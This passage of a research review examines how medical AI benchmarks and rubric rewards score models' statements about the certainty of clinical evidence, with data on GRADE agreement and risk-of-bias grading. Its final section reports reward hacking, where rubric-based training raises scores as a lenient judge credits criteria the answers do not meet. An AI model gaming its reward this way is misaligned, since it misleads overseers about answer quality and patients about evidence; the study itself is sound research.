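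Three judge models vote on each criterion. The score is the weighted points earned, minus penalties, divided by the points available, and a single dangerous error reduces it to zero. The judges agreed with the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77.

| Type of question | Example | Questions | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
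| Factual recall | How soon to re-scan a lung nodule | 39 | 0.72 |
| Explanation | Why some nodules are commoner in younger non-smokers | 29 | 0.70 |
| Decision the guideline fully supports | Next step after a screening scan | 17 | 0.68 |
| Decision it only partly supports | Managing a nodule during pregnancy | 7 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 scored highest of the five models at the last level, and the other four scored below 0.35. Chen and colleagues describe answers that alternated between overconfident extrapolation and vagueness and rarely expressed uncertainty. Newer models have since replaced all five.

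The drop from 0.68 to 0.45 is the most informative comparison, because both levels use patient cases. But the last level has only seven questions, so one answer that scored 0 instead of 0.7 would lower the average by 0.10. All five models scored lower at this level, but that doesn't solve the problem, because they answered the same seven questions, which may be hard for reasons other than sparse evidence. The rates of dangerous errors are just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4's rate rose from 3.3% on factual questions to 25% at the last level, but the seven questions have only about 16 criteria for such errors, so 25% is about four of them.

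"Partly supported" also differs from low certainty. The pregnancy example has no direct guideline recommendation, so a doctor has to extrapolate from other patients, which would count as indirectness under GRADE. A treatment that the guideline recommends based on poor trials could still count as fully supported. Chen and colleagues also excluded cases without adequate evidence, which removed the questions where the best answer would have been that nobody knows.

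One scoring rule could discourage statements about evidence. Software compares each part of an answer with the positive criteria and applies a small penalty to any part that matches none of them. If no criterion for a question mentions certainty, the software could treat the sentence "this recommendation rests on low-certainty evidence" as irrelevant and deduct points. A developer who reused the rubric as a reward would then train the model to leave that sentence out.

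*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used NCCN guidelines more literally, turning 55 decision trees for 17 cancers into 7,747 multiple-choice questions about the next step in a patient's care. GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models tested, choosing the guideline's step 64.4% of the time. When the researchers put the relevant tree in the prompt, the highest score rose to 78.3%.

In one question, about a teenager with a bone cancer that had spread to the lungs, the correct option was "Consider WLI" (whole lung irradiation). Models only had to choose the right letter, so the score doesn't depend on whether a model would tell the family to consider the treatment or to have it. A reward based on these questions would therefore train a model to follow the guideline without affecting how firmly it words its advice.

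### Heart guidelines and Cochrane reviews

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, used sources that already carry evidence ratings. They collected 2,581 American Heart Association recommendations and asked models whether evidence supported each one, how strong the recommendation was and how good the evidence was. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, answered the first question correctly 94.0% of the time.

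That leaves about 155 errors. Of these, 81 concerned recommendations based on limited data, 20 concerned those based on expert opinion, and only three concerned those based on level A evidence, the best grade. Class 2b recommendations, which are weak, accounted for 115 of the errors.

These are counts, and Wang and Chen don't report how many recommendations each level contained, so limited-data recommendations could have more errors simply because there are more of them. A rough calculation suggests this isn't the whole explanation. If the error rate were 6% at every level, 81 errors would imply about 1,350 limited-data recommendations, more than half the set, and three errors would imply only about 50 at level A.

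Some of these errors may not be failures, however. If the reference answer says that a recommendation based on expert opinion is supported by evidence, a model that answers "unknown" loses the point, though many reviewers would find that answer reasonable. Training on such labels could make a model less sceptical of weakly supported recommendations.

GPT-4o-mini rated evidence quality in roughly the right order, but its ratings were too close together. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave level A evidence an average of 4.1 to 4.2, and limited data and expert opinion 3.6 to 3.8. It did not clearly separate randomised from non-randomised evidence at level B. A reader shown 3.7 out of 5 would be unlikely to guess that a recommendation rested on expert opinion. The model may have inferred recommendation strength from the wording, since one of the published examples says that a heart scan "is reasonable",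 which is the association's standard phrase for Class 2a.

Wang and Chen also used 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews. From each abstract, GPT-4o generated a question, the correct answer ("yes", "no" or "no evidence") and a label for the quality of the evidence. The tested models received only the question. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but gave the right quality label for only 38.8%.

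This is close to a direct test of whether a model can state an evidence grade, but it probably understates what GPT-5 could do. One of the five labels was "missing", presumably for abstracts that gave no rating, and a model given only the question has no information about what an abstract left out. An answer one level away from the correct grade also counted as completely wrong. On the other hand, Wang and Chen don't report how common each label was, so always giving the most frequent one might have scored nearly as well. The labels also contain errors. In a manual check of 100 items, 86 were fully consistent with the abstract.

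A model that scores poorly on stated grades may still have information about the strength of the evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that this strength could be recovered from the models' internal activations but not from the grades they stated. If so, training with a reward would partly involve getting the model to include information it already has in its answers, which should be easier than teaching it that information from scratch.

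Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 was weakest on questions whose correct answer was "no evidence". It identified 37% of these questions (recall), and 30% of its "no evidence" answers were right (precision). They conclude that the model tends to answer confidently and reports uncertainty too rarely.

GPT-5 identified 37% of the 1,054 questions for which "no evidence" was the correct answer, or about 390. If those were 30% of its "no evidence" answers, it gave that answer about 1,300 times, which is more often than it should have. The problem was therefore that GPT-5 gave this answer to the wrong questions, not that it was reluctant to give it. A reward that simply encouraged more hedging would make this worse.

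GPT-5 also did better on well-known research, with 79.1% correct for the most cited reviews and 59.1% for the least cited. When Wang and Chen gave it the original review's abstract for 500 questions it had answered incorrectly, it got 79% of them right. When they instead gave it three other abstracts from a search of PubMed, the medical literature database, it got only 23% right. GPT-5 could therefore usually report a review's conclusion when given the abstract, which supports including the evidence summary in training questions.

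### Reading the trials without the review

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could reach reviewers' conclusions from the underlying studies alone. Their test set, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the model received the abstracts or full texts of the studies that the reviewers had used. It had to classify the outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect as uncertain, or the data as insufficient.

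The difference between the last two answers matters for evidence grades. "Insufficient data" meant that no study had properly examined the comparison. "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analysed the studies and still couldn't draw a firm conclusion, which is close to GRADE's "the evidence is very uncertain".

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Both are old models now. Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty rating in the original review. Across all models, recall was highest when the treatment clearly raised or lowered an outcome and lowest when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", where the models often gave a plausible but more definite answer.

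These two patterns may be largely the same. Reviews that rate the evidence very low often conclude that the effect is uncertain, so the questions with the weakest evidence probably had the hardest correct answer. The question wording may also have contributed, since every question asked whether an outcome was "higher, lower, or the same", and the options for uncertainty appeared only in the list of permitted answers.

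Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism, citing questions where the individual studies seemed to disagree with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and 41% when none did. A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies reached, for instance by finding that three small trials reporting a benefit were all too badly run to trust.

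However, the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed with the review. If it misread a trial the first time, it would probably misread it again, so part of the gap comes from the measurement method. The low recall for uncertain effects doesn't depend on that step, so it is stronger evidence of a lack of scepticism.

The pattern persisted when the researchers prompted the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence. A model can write out a grade for each study and still draw a conclusion that ignores those grades, so a process reward would have to check that the final claim follows from the steps.

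### A benchmark that stores the certainty of its evidence

The most recent results come from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026). Physicians in China wrote 1,536 items with 6,411 criteria, and each criterion that makes a medical claim has a link to the exact passage supporting it. The passages come from about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents.

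The record behind a criterion has separate fields for the type of source, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. The source field has three tiers, with evidence-based guidelines and regulatory safety documents at the top. The other two fields contain what the source reported, and the software doesn't infer any field from another. The American Thoracic Society's advice on steroids for severe pneumonia would be top tier, low certainty and conditional. Its advice against steroids in non-severe cases would have the same tier and certainty but would be marked strong. A developer could use these records to score certainty and strength separately.

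The physicians also matched the wording of the criteria to the certainty of the evidence, distinguishing phrases such as "suggestive of", "highly suspicious for" and "diagnostic of" rather than rewarding any hedge. But these phrases mostly describe how strongly a patient's results point to a diagnosis. A doctor may need a cautious phrase even when the evidence about a test is excellent, because a well-studied test can still give a result that is only suggestive.

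The items come in three levels, and Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems on them, including GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3 and two medical products.

| Level | Items | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about guidelines | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Short cases that state the clinical question | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory reports with no stated problem | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

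All ten systems scored almost perfectly on knowledge of the guidelines, but none earned half the points on the laboratory reports. GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.374 on the short cases and 0.313 on the reports. Of the two medical products, Baichuan-M4 led on the short cases and OpenEvidence led on the reports, though the researchers used OpenEvidence through its website, under different conditions from the rest. The test levels differ in format and criteria, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gap in scores to difficulty.

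For the laboratory reports, they scored each stage of the reasoning.

| Stage | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculating clinical scores | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Matching the findings to evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
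| Avoiding critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

The low score of 0.165 for matching evidence partly reflects the prompts, which asked only for an interpretation of the case. To earn these points, an answer had to state the relevant rule and name a source, most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. An answer could apply the right rule without stating it, which would explain why every system scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it. An answer that relied on an equivalent international guideline may also have missed these points.

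Presenting conditional evidence as a definitive diagnosis counts as a critical error, and a single critical error removes all the points for the item. An overly cautious answer would normally lose only the points for the criteria it failed to meet. Used as a reward, this scoring would discourage overstatement much more strongly than vagueness. That imbalance is defensible in medicine but could encourage blanket hedging.

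The judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Agreement was weakest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. On that question, the judge's kappa was 0.70, and the individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. A reward would therefore be noisiest on the criteria most directly about the use of evidence. The researchers checked the judge only on the laboratory reports, with answers from one model.

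They also measured the effect of length by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers. Scores rose by 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. A length correction of that size would barely discourage a statement about evidence. Adding "The evidence for this is of low certainty", which has about 40 characters, would lower the score by less than 0.003. The heavy length penalties that Lamparth and colleagues tested were far larger.

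### How the benchmarks would score one added word

One of the two earlier answers about severe pneumonia says that steroids reduce deaths, and the other says that they may. Only the second fits the panel's low rating, but most of these designs would give both answers the same score.

| Benchmark | What earns points | Would "may" change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Criteria a physician chose for the conversation | Only if one of them covers certainty |
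| GAPS, by Chen and colleagues | Criteria an agent drew from a guideline and its citations | Only if one of them covers certainty |
| MedGUIDE, by Li and colleagues | The next step in a decision tree | No |
| Cochrane questions, by Wang and Chen | An answer and a separate quality label | No, but the label would be scored |
| MedEvidence, by Polzak and colleagues | One of five conclusions | No, since both answers mean "lower" |
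| Evidence-traceable benchmark, by Zhao and colleagues | Criteria worded to match the certainty | Probably, if a criterion covers the claim |

Only Wang and Chen's quality labels score a stated grade directly, and those labels sit apart from the sentence a patient would read.

Zhao and colleagues already have most of what a better test would need. They could report the scores for their criteria at each level of the stored certainty rating, which they haven't yet done, and add a criterion that checks whether the answer conveys that rating. If scores on the new criterion fell as certainty fell while scores for medical content stayed level, the problem would be how models describe weak evidence, and a reward for wording could address it. If both fell, the models would also need better access to the evidence.

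## How far human reviewers and models agree on evidence grades

A reward for stating the strength of evidence needs a reference grade for each question and a judge that compares answers with it. Errors in either limit what the policy can learn. Suppose a policy always states the grade that a second, equally careful panel would give. If that panel agrees with the reference grade on 70% of questions and the judge misreads 10% of answers, this excellent policy earns credit on only 66% of them. (On 63% the grades match and the judge sees it, and on 3% they differ and the judge misses it.)

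The two kinds of error also affect training differently. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so random misreadings by the judge tend to cancel out over many answers. A wrong reference grade applies to every answer in the group, so training keeps pushing the policy towards that grade.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same category. Some of those matches are luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

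κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their usual mix of ratings but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, two reviewers sort 100 outcomes into lower certainty (low or very low) and higher certainty (moderate or high). Each puts 60 in the lower group and 40 in the higher. They agree on 70, so raw agreement is 70%. By chance, both would choose "lower" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and "higher" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.38.

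Now suppose each reviewer puts 90 outcomes in the lower group and they agree on 84. Raw agreement has gone up, but expected agreement is now 82%, so kappa falls to 0.11. Real ratings can be just as lopsided. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, had two experienced reviewers rate 128 studies on eight possible sources of bias. The reviewers gave the same rating 81.2% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.14, because the consensus rating was "low risk" in 924 of 1,007 cases. (This was a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.)

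Researchers usually call agreement slight for a kappa up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

### How well trained people agree on GRADE ratings

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, tested 15 members of the GRADE Working Group and 10 students of health research methods. After two training exercises, each person rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Inter-rater reliability for two raters was 0.27 among the members and 0.31 among the students when they rated by impression. It rose to 0.72 and 0.66 when they used GRADE.

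Four raters reached a reliability of 0.79 to 0.84. Reliability that rises with the number of raters usually describes their average rating. If that is true here, the standard formula implies only about 0.49 to 0.56 for a single rater, which is what a developer on a small budget would probably use.

*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) reports less favourable results. Pairs of reviewers with at least four years' experience graded the evidence in three of their centre's reviews. The table gives kappa where the researchers could calculate it, and raw percentage agreement where they couldn't because at least one reviewer gave every outcome the same rating.

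| Domain | Bronchiolitis (51 ratings) | Rotator cuff tears (24) | Hip fracture pain (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Reviewers had difficulty grading imprecision in all three reviews. Often nobody had pooled the studies, so there was no confidence interval to compare with a threshold, and some areas of medicine had no accepted threshold. The reviewers were also unsure whether the usual sample-size rules applied when a treatment made no difference. They struggled to combine risk-of-bias scores for individual studies into one judgement on the whole set, especially when the studies weren't randomised.

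Each review had only one pair of raters, so a low agreement score may reflect those two people's habits. The pairs also hadn't done Mustafa's shared training exercises, and the two studies used different statistics. Still, the gap between their results suggests that agreement depends heavily on how much the raters decide together in advance.

Later work falls between these results. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) report in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* that earlier studies found fair to substantial agreement on the overall grade. In one of those studies, reviewers agreed most on imprecision and risk of bias and least on indirectness. Hartling's result for imprecision was nearly the opposite. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review, one reviewer's GRADE ratings agreed with those of three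 colleagues at kappas of 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00.

### When guideline bodies disagree

Separate panels can differ in more ways than two reviewers on one team, because they may choose different outcomes, thresholds or grading systems. *Systematic Review of Evidence-Based Guidelines on Medication Therapy* found eight grading systems in 13 guidelines on upper respiratory infections in children. Only four used GRADE, so a developer would have to convert the other nine guidelines' grades or leave them out.

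Guidelines that cite the same trials may still give different advice, as McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007) note in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 COVID-19 recommendations with reference recommendations on the same questions. Eight agreed in both direction and strength, 28 agreed in direction only, and eight went in the opposite direction. Only one recommendation stated its strength explicitly, so the 28 that agreed in direction only are hard to interpret.

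These comparisons concern recommendations, and two panels can give different advice even when they rate the evidence identically. The two steroid guidelines described earlier did differ on certainty, which one panel rated "low" and the other "moderate", but one pair can't show how common such differences are. The choice of method can also change a grade. *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* compared GRADE with CINeMA, another system for rating analyses that combine trials of several treatments, and found moderate to substantial agreement.

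### Models judging the risk of bias

Most tests of language models on evidence grading cover one component of a grade, the risk of bias in individual trials. Cochrane reviewers assess this with a standard tool. Its current version, RoB 2, includes questions on randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. Reviewers then reach an overall verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

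Human verdicts are an unreliable reference here. In the letter *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, Sahu (2026) cites a kappa of 0.16 among experienced reviewers using RoB 2 and 0.02 between Cochrane reviewers and outside panels.

Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, took 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. They gave Claude 2 detailed instructions that didn't name the risk-of-bias tool, to discourage it from recalling published verdicts, and used the most common result of three runs. Claude 2 matched the Cochrane authors' overall verdict for 41% of trials, with a kappa of 0.22. Kappas for the bias domains ranged from 0.10 for selective reporting to 0.31 for missing data. Results with Claude 3 were similar.

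ChatGPT-4o did somewhat better on raw agreement. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave it the methods sections of 75 trials and compared its judgments with Cochrane's, using the older version of the risk-of-bias tool. They matched in 50.7% of cases. Chance would have produced 37.1%, so kappa was again 0.22. Rose and colleagues cite agreement between human reviewers ranging from 16% to 81%, which puts the model near the middle of that range.

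Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials, half for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and half for the effect of sticking to it. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, compared a customised GPT-4 with their own team's verdicts on 36 trials. Newer models have replaced all of these, and Adam and colleagues used more recent ones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3, supplying them with the passages that the human reviewers had found relevant.

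The last column below shows what a program would have scored by giving every study the reviewers' most common verdict.

| Model | Material | Agreement with reviewers | Always giving the commonest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 75 trials | 50.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 trials, effect of assignment | 57.5% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 trials, effect of adherence | 70% | 100% |
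| Customised GPT-4 | 36 trials | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 128 observational studies, by domain | 64.5% | 92% |
| Gemini-3 | The same 128 studies | 50.7% | 92% |

The program would have beaten the model in every row, although its kappa would be 0 because it doesn't distinguish between studies. ChatGPT-4o's kappa of 0.22 means that it detected some real differences between trials. The customised GPT-4 reached only 0.05. Huang's 70%, apparently the best result in the table, doesn't show whether the model can distinguish high-risk trials from others, because both the Cochrane authors and Huang's own reviewers had rated all 20 trials high risk.

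Merging categories also makes agreement look better. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) counted "some concerns" and "high risk" as the same answer. With that scoring, o3-mini-high, an older reasoning model, gave the right overall verdict for 79.3% of 29 trials in one run and 86.2% in another. When Rose and colleagues merged the equivalent categories, ChatGPT-4o's agreement rose from 50.7% to 70.7%, but its kappa stayed at 0.22.

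The direction of a model's rating errors may matter more for a reward than their number. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human consensus in 32.6% of its ratings and more lenient in 2.9%. If a developer used such ratings to build reference grades, the policy would learn to understate the certainty of evidence, and adding more questions wouldn't correct this. Rerunning the same model doesn't help much either. GPT-5-mini gave identical ratings in all five runs for 62% of judgements, and taking the majority verdict barely changed its performance.

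Models do better when the question is narrow. ChatGPT-4o matched reviewers on bias from randomisation in 78.7% of trials. In 55 of the 74 disagreements that Lai and colleagues examined, o3-mini-high had found the same facts as the Cochrane reviewers but interpreted them differently. RoB 2 comes with an algorithm that turns answers to short factual questions into a verdict, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't always follow it. When Huang and colleagues applied the algorithm to the model's answers, agreement on the adherence trials rose from 70% to 90%. A developer building a process reward could likewise have the model answer short factual questions and use ordinary code to combine the answers.

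### Systems that assign a full grade

Šuster and colleagues built EvidenceGRADEr, a machine-learning system that rates a whole body of evidence. They trained it on 13,440 graded outcomes from 2,252 Cochrane reviews and measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses cases of a grade or assigns the grade wrongly. It scored about 0.5 across the four grades, and 0.74 when the researchers merged high with moderate and low with very low.

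EvidenceGRADEr also predicted why reviewers had rated the evidence down. It scored 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but always predicting these two reasons would have scored 0.74 and 0.71. For the three rarer reasons it scored only 0.3 to 0.4. Its inputs included the finished review's abstract and conclusions, and removing these hurt its performance most. Cochrane authors often word their conclusions to fit the grade, so EvidenceGRADEr may have learned partly to recognise the reviewers' grade from their wording.

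A more recent tool, URSE, applies fixed rules adapted from GRADE, with some human input. According to *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), it matched human grades in 63.2% of cases across 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. That equals the highest kappa for an overall grade among Hartling's pairs of human reviewers. URSE's accuracy was 0.97 in judging whether there were enough participants and 0.73 in judging risk of bias.

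Few studies have compared current general-purpose models' evidence grades with those of human reviewers. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, a 2026 study of research on microbes and cancer, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 rated the strength of evidence on a five-point scale. Most ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. The test had only 24 items and didn't use GRADE's scale, on which one level can separate "low" from "moderate".

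The GRADE Working Group is developing its own tool, GRADErater, which Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-enabled GRADE*. It applies explicit decision rules under human oversight, and the group plans to add generative AI later. A first version is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and interface.

### Grading afresh or checking a published grade

A judge used to compute a reward could either grade the evidence and compare its grade with the one in the answer, or receive a published grade and check whether the answer matches it.

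Grading evidence from scratch is hard even for a model that reads every trial correctly. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) lists what a person still has to specify for the AI tool his group is building, including the exact question, the source for patients' baseline risk, the threshold, the minimal important difference for each outcome, the statistical model and the point at which high-risk studies dominate the evidence. A judge that sees only a patient's question and a chatbot's reply has none of this information. It would have to make each of these choices itself, so its grade could differ from a panel's without either being wrong.

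The second task is easier because the panel has already made those choices. The judge only has to find the sentence about the right outcome and check whether its wording fits the grade in the prompt.

The available figures suggest that models agree more closely with human reviewers when the judgments are simpler. Judges that checked answers against written criteria reached kappas of 0.77 in Chen's lung cancer benchmark and 0.70 on the hardest criteria in Zhao's, compared with about 0.2 for the models that judged risk of bias. The studies used different material, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, also found that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 agreed with human raters more closely on simple checklists than on RoB 2. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, the highest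 kappa for any checklist item rose from 0.43 to 0.76 when the researchers reduced a four-point scale to yes or no. A criterion such as "describes the evidence on deaths as low certainty" already calls for a yes-or-no answer.

Checking can also fail, because the judge can misread a paraphrase or apply the evidence grade for deaths to a sentence about side effects. It will also give full credit to an answer that repeats a bad grade, and it can't score questions that no panel has graded.

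To fill those gaps, developers could have a model and a person grade each outcome separately and send disagreements to a second person. Woelfle, Ioannidis and Hemkens (2024), in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, tested this kind of pairing with models that are now old. On AMSTAR, a checklist for the quality of systematic reviews, pairs reached 91% to 95% accuracy while deferring 27% to 30% of items. On PRECIS-2, a more complex tool, they reached only 80% to 86% accuracy while deferring more than 70%. A full GRADE rating is probably more like PRECIS-2, so pairing might save little work.

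### Is disagreement an error or a finding?

When careful graders give different grades, a developer can average them into one reference or keep the split.

There is a good case for averaging reviewers' ratings, since many disagreements have nothing to do with the evidence. Some of Hartling's reviewers reserved "very low" for outcomes with no studies, while others used it for poor studies. Lai and colleagues found an apparent typing error in one Cochrane assessment that affected three domains. In one run, o3-mini-high happened to match the error in one domain, so its accuracy there fell when the researchers corrected the assessment. Mustafa's raters became more than twice as reliable once they followed GRADE's rules, which suggests much of their earlier disagreement came from lacking a shared method. If the remaining errors are random, the median of several ratings will usually be closer to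 the truth than a single rating.

Averaging grades does harm when graders have answered different questions. In the steroid example, panels with different thresholds could correctly give the same trials different grades, so averaging wouldn't correct an error. Even with the same threshold, a split between "low" and "moderate" may mean the evidence lies near the boundary, and a policy trained only on medians wouldn't learn that.

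Developers should therefore handle a disagreement according to its cause. They can correct mistakes and store a separate reference for each threshold. If graders with the same question and facts still differ, the split is worth keeping, and developers can use the ranked probability score described earlier to reward a policy for reporting it.

Collecting such splits takes a lot of reviewers' time. Šuster and colleagues cite a median of 30 minutes for an experienced reviewer to grade one outcome, so four graders would need about 2,000 hours in total for 1,000 outcomes, even with the underlying reviews already finished. Four graders also give only a rough estimate of how graders overall would split, since a group of four would be unanimous one time in eight even if graders overall were evenly divided between two levels.

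Panels could supply some of this information with almost no extra work by publishing the rating each member gave before discussion. In Mustafa's study, reliability did not improve when pairs agreed on a joint rating, so the separate ratings may be as informative as the final one. Developers could then pay for extra graders only where the published ratings conflict.

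## Training experiments with general medical rubrics

Several research groups have trained policies on medical rubrics whose criteria were not based on evidence grades. Their experiments still indicate how an evidence criterion would work, because developers would most likely add it to a similar rubric as one criterion among many.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with both rubric rewards described earlier. They call the weighted share of criteria met "explicit aggregation" and the judge's single overall score "implicit aggregation". Explicit aggregation lets a developer set the weight of a certainty criterion and see which answers failed it. Implicit aggregation doesn't show how much a missing statement of certainty lowered the score.

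Implicit aggregation did best on HealthBench. The policy trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In another experiment, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

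| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models wrote rubrics as useful as the physicians' only when they had a reference answer to work from. If that answer doesn't mention the certainty of the evidence, the rubric probably won't either.

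For example, one published rubric is for grading answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. Its seven criteria include the correct formula, a "clear recommendation" of about 150 milliequivalents, and the reason for correcting the acidity only partly at first. None concerns the evidence for that dose, so an answer could present the dose as settled fact and still earn full marks, and would gain nothing by correctly noting that the evidence is weak.

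Pitfall criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, could in principle penalise overstatement. Gunjal and colleagues found that the score stayed at 37.2% when they removed these criteria, and they suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge during both training and evaluation, so any habit in the trained model's answers that misled the judge during training would also have raised the final score.

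### Other medical rewards, and what their developers disclose

*InfiMed-ORBIT* describes a method that generates medical dialogues and builds rubrics for them during training. With only 2,000 samples, the method raised a small Qwen model's score on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones and used a model to select those relevant to each question. Training on them worked about as well as training on the physicians' original criteria, but the researchers warn that a trained model may neglect "unmeasured but clinically relevant factors".

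Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scores several dimensions of an answer separately, then added up the scores (*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*). Their policy, Shanzhi-M1, scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on the hard subset.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, added a safety veto, a penalty so large that one violation outweighs everything else an answer can earn. They report gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance on their own benchmark.

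Several of these papers are also companies' accounts of their own rewards. Jin and colleagues work for Shanghai Mingpin Medical Data Technology, which has released Shanzhi-M1. They publish the formulas and name some dimensions, such as "Information Accuracy and Credibility", but don't give the full list or the rubrics, so readers can't tell whether any part of the reward covers the certainty of evidence. Outsiders could check the rewards from two other companies. Yang and colleagues, from Optum AI, list all 29 of their criteria in an appendix, and Geng and colleagues, from Xunfei Healthcare Technology, say they have released their data, reward model and benchmark.

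OpenAI's published material on HealthBench describes how the company evaluates health answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, reports that frontier evaluations on HealthBench now penalise longer answers. A company can measure something in its finished models without rewarding it in training, so an evaluation of ChatGPT doesn't show what reward was used to train it.

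### When the judge gives credit too easily

A rubric score can rise because answers are improving or because of reward hacking, in which training raises the score while moving answers away from the quality it is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. A judge can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or a rubric can leave out something important.

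The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the Qwen model's answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics.

The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three frontier models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

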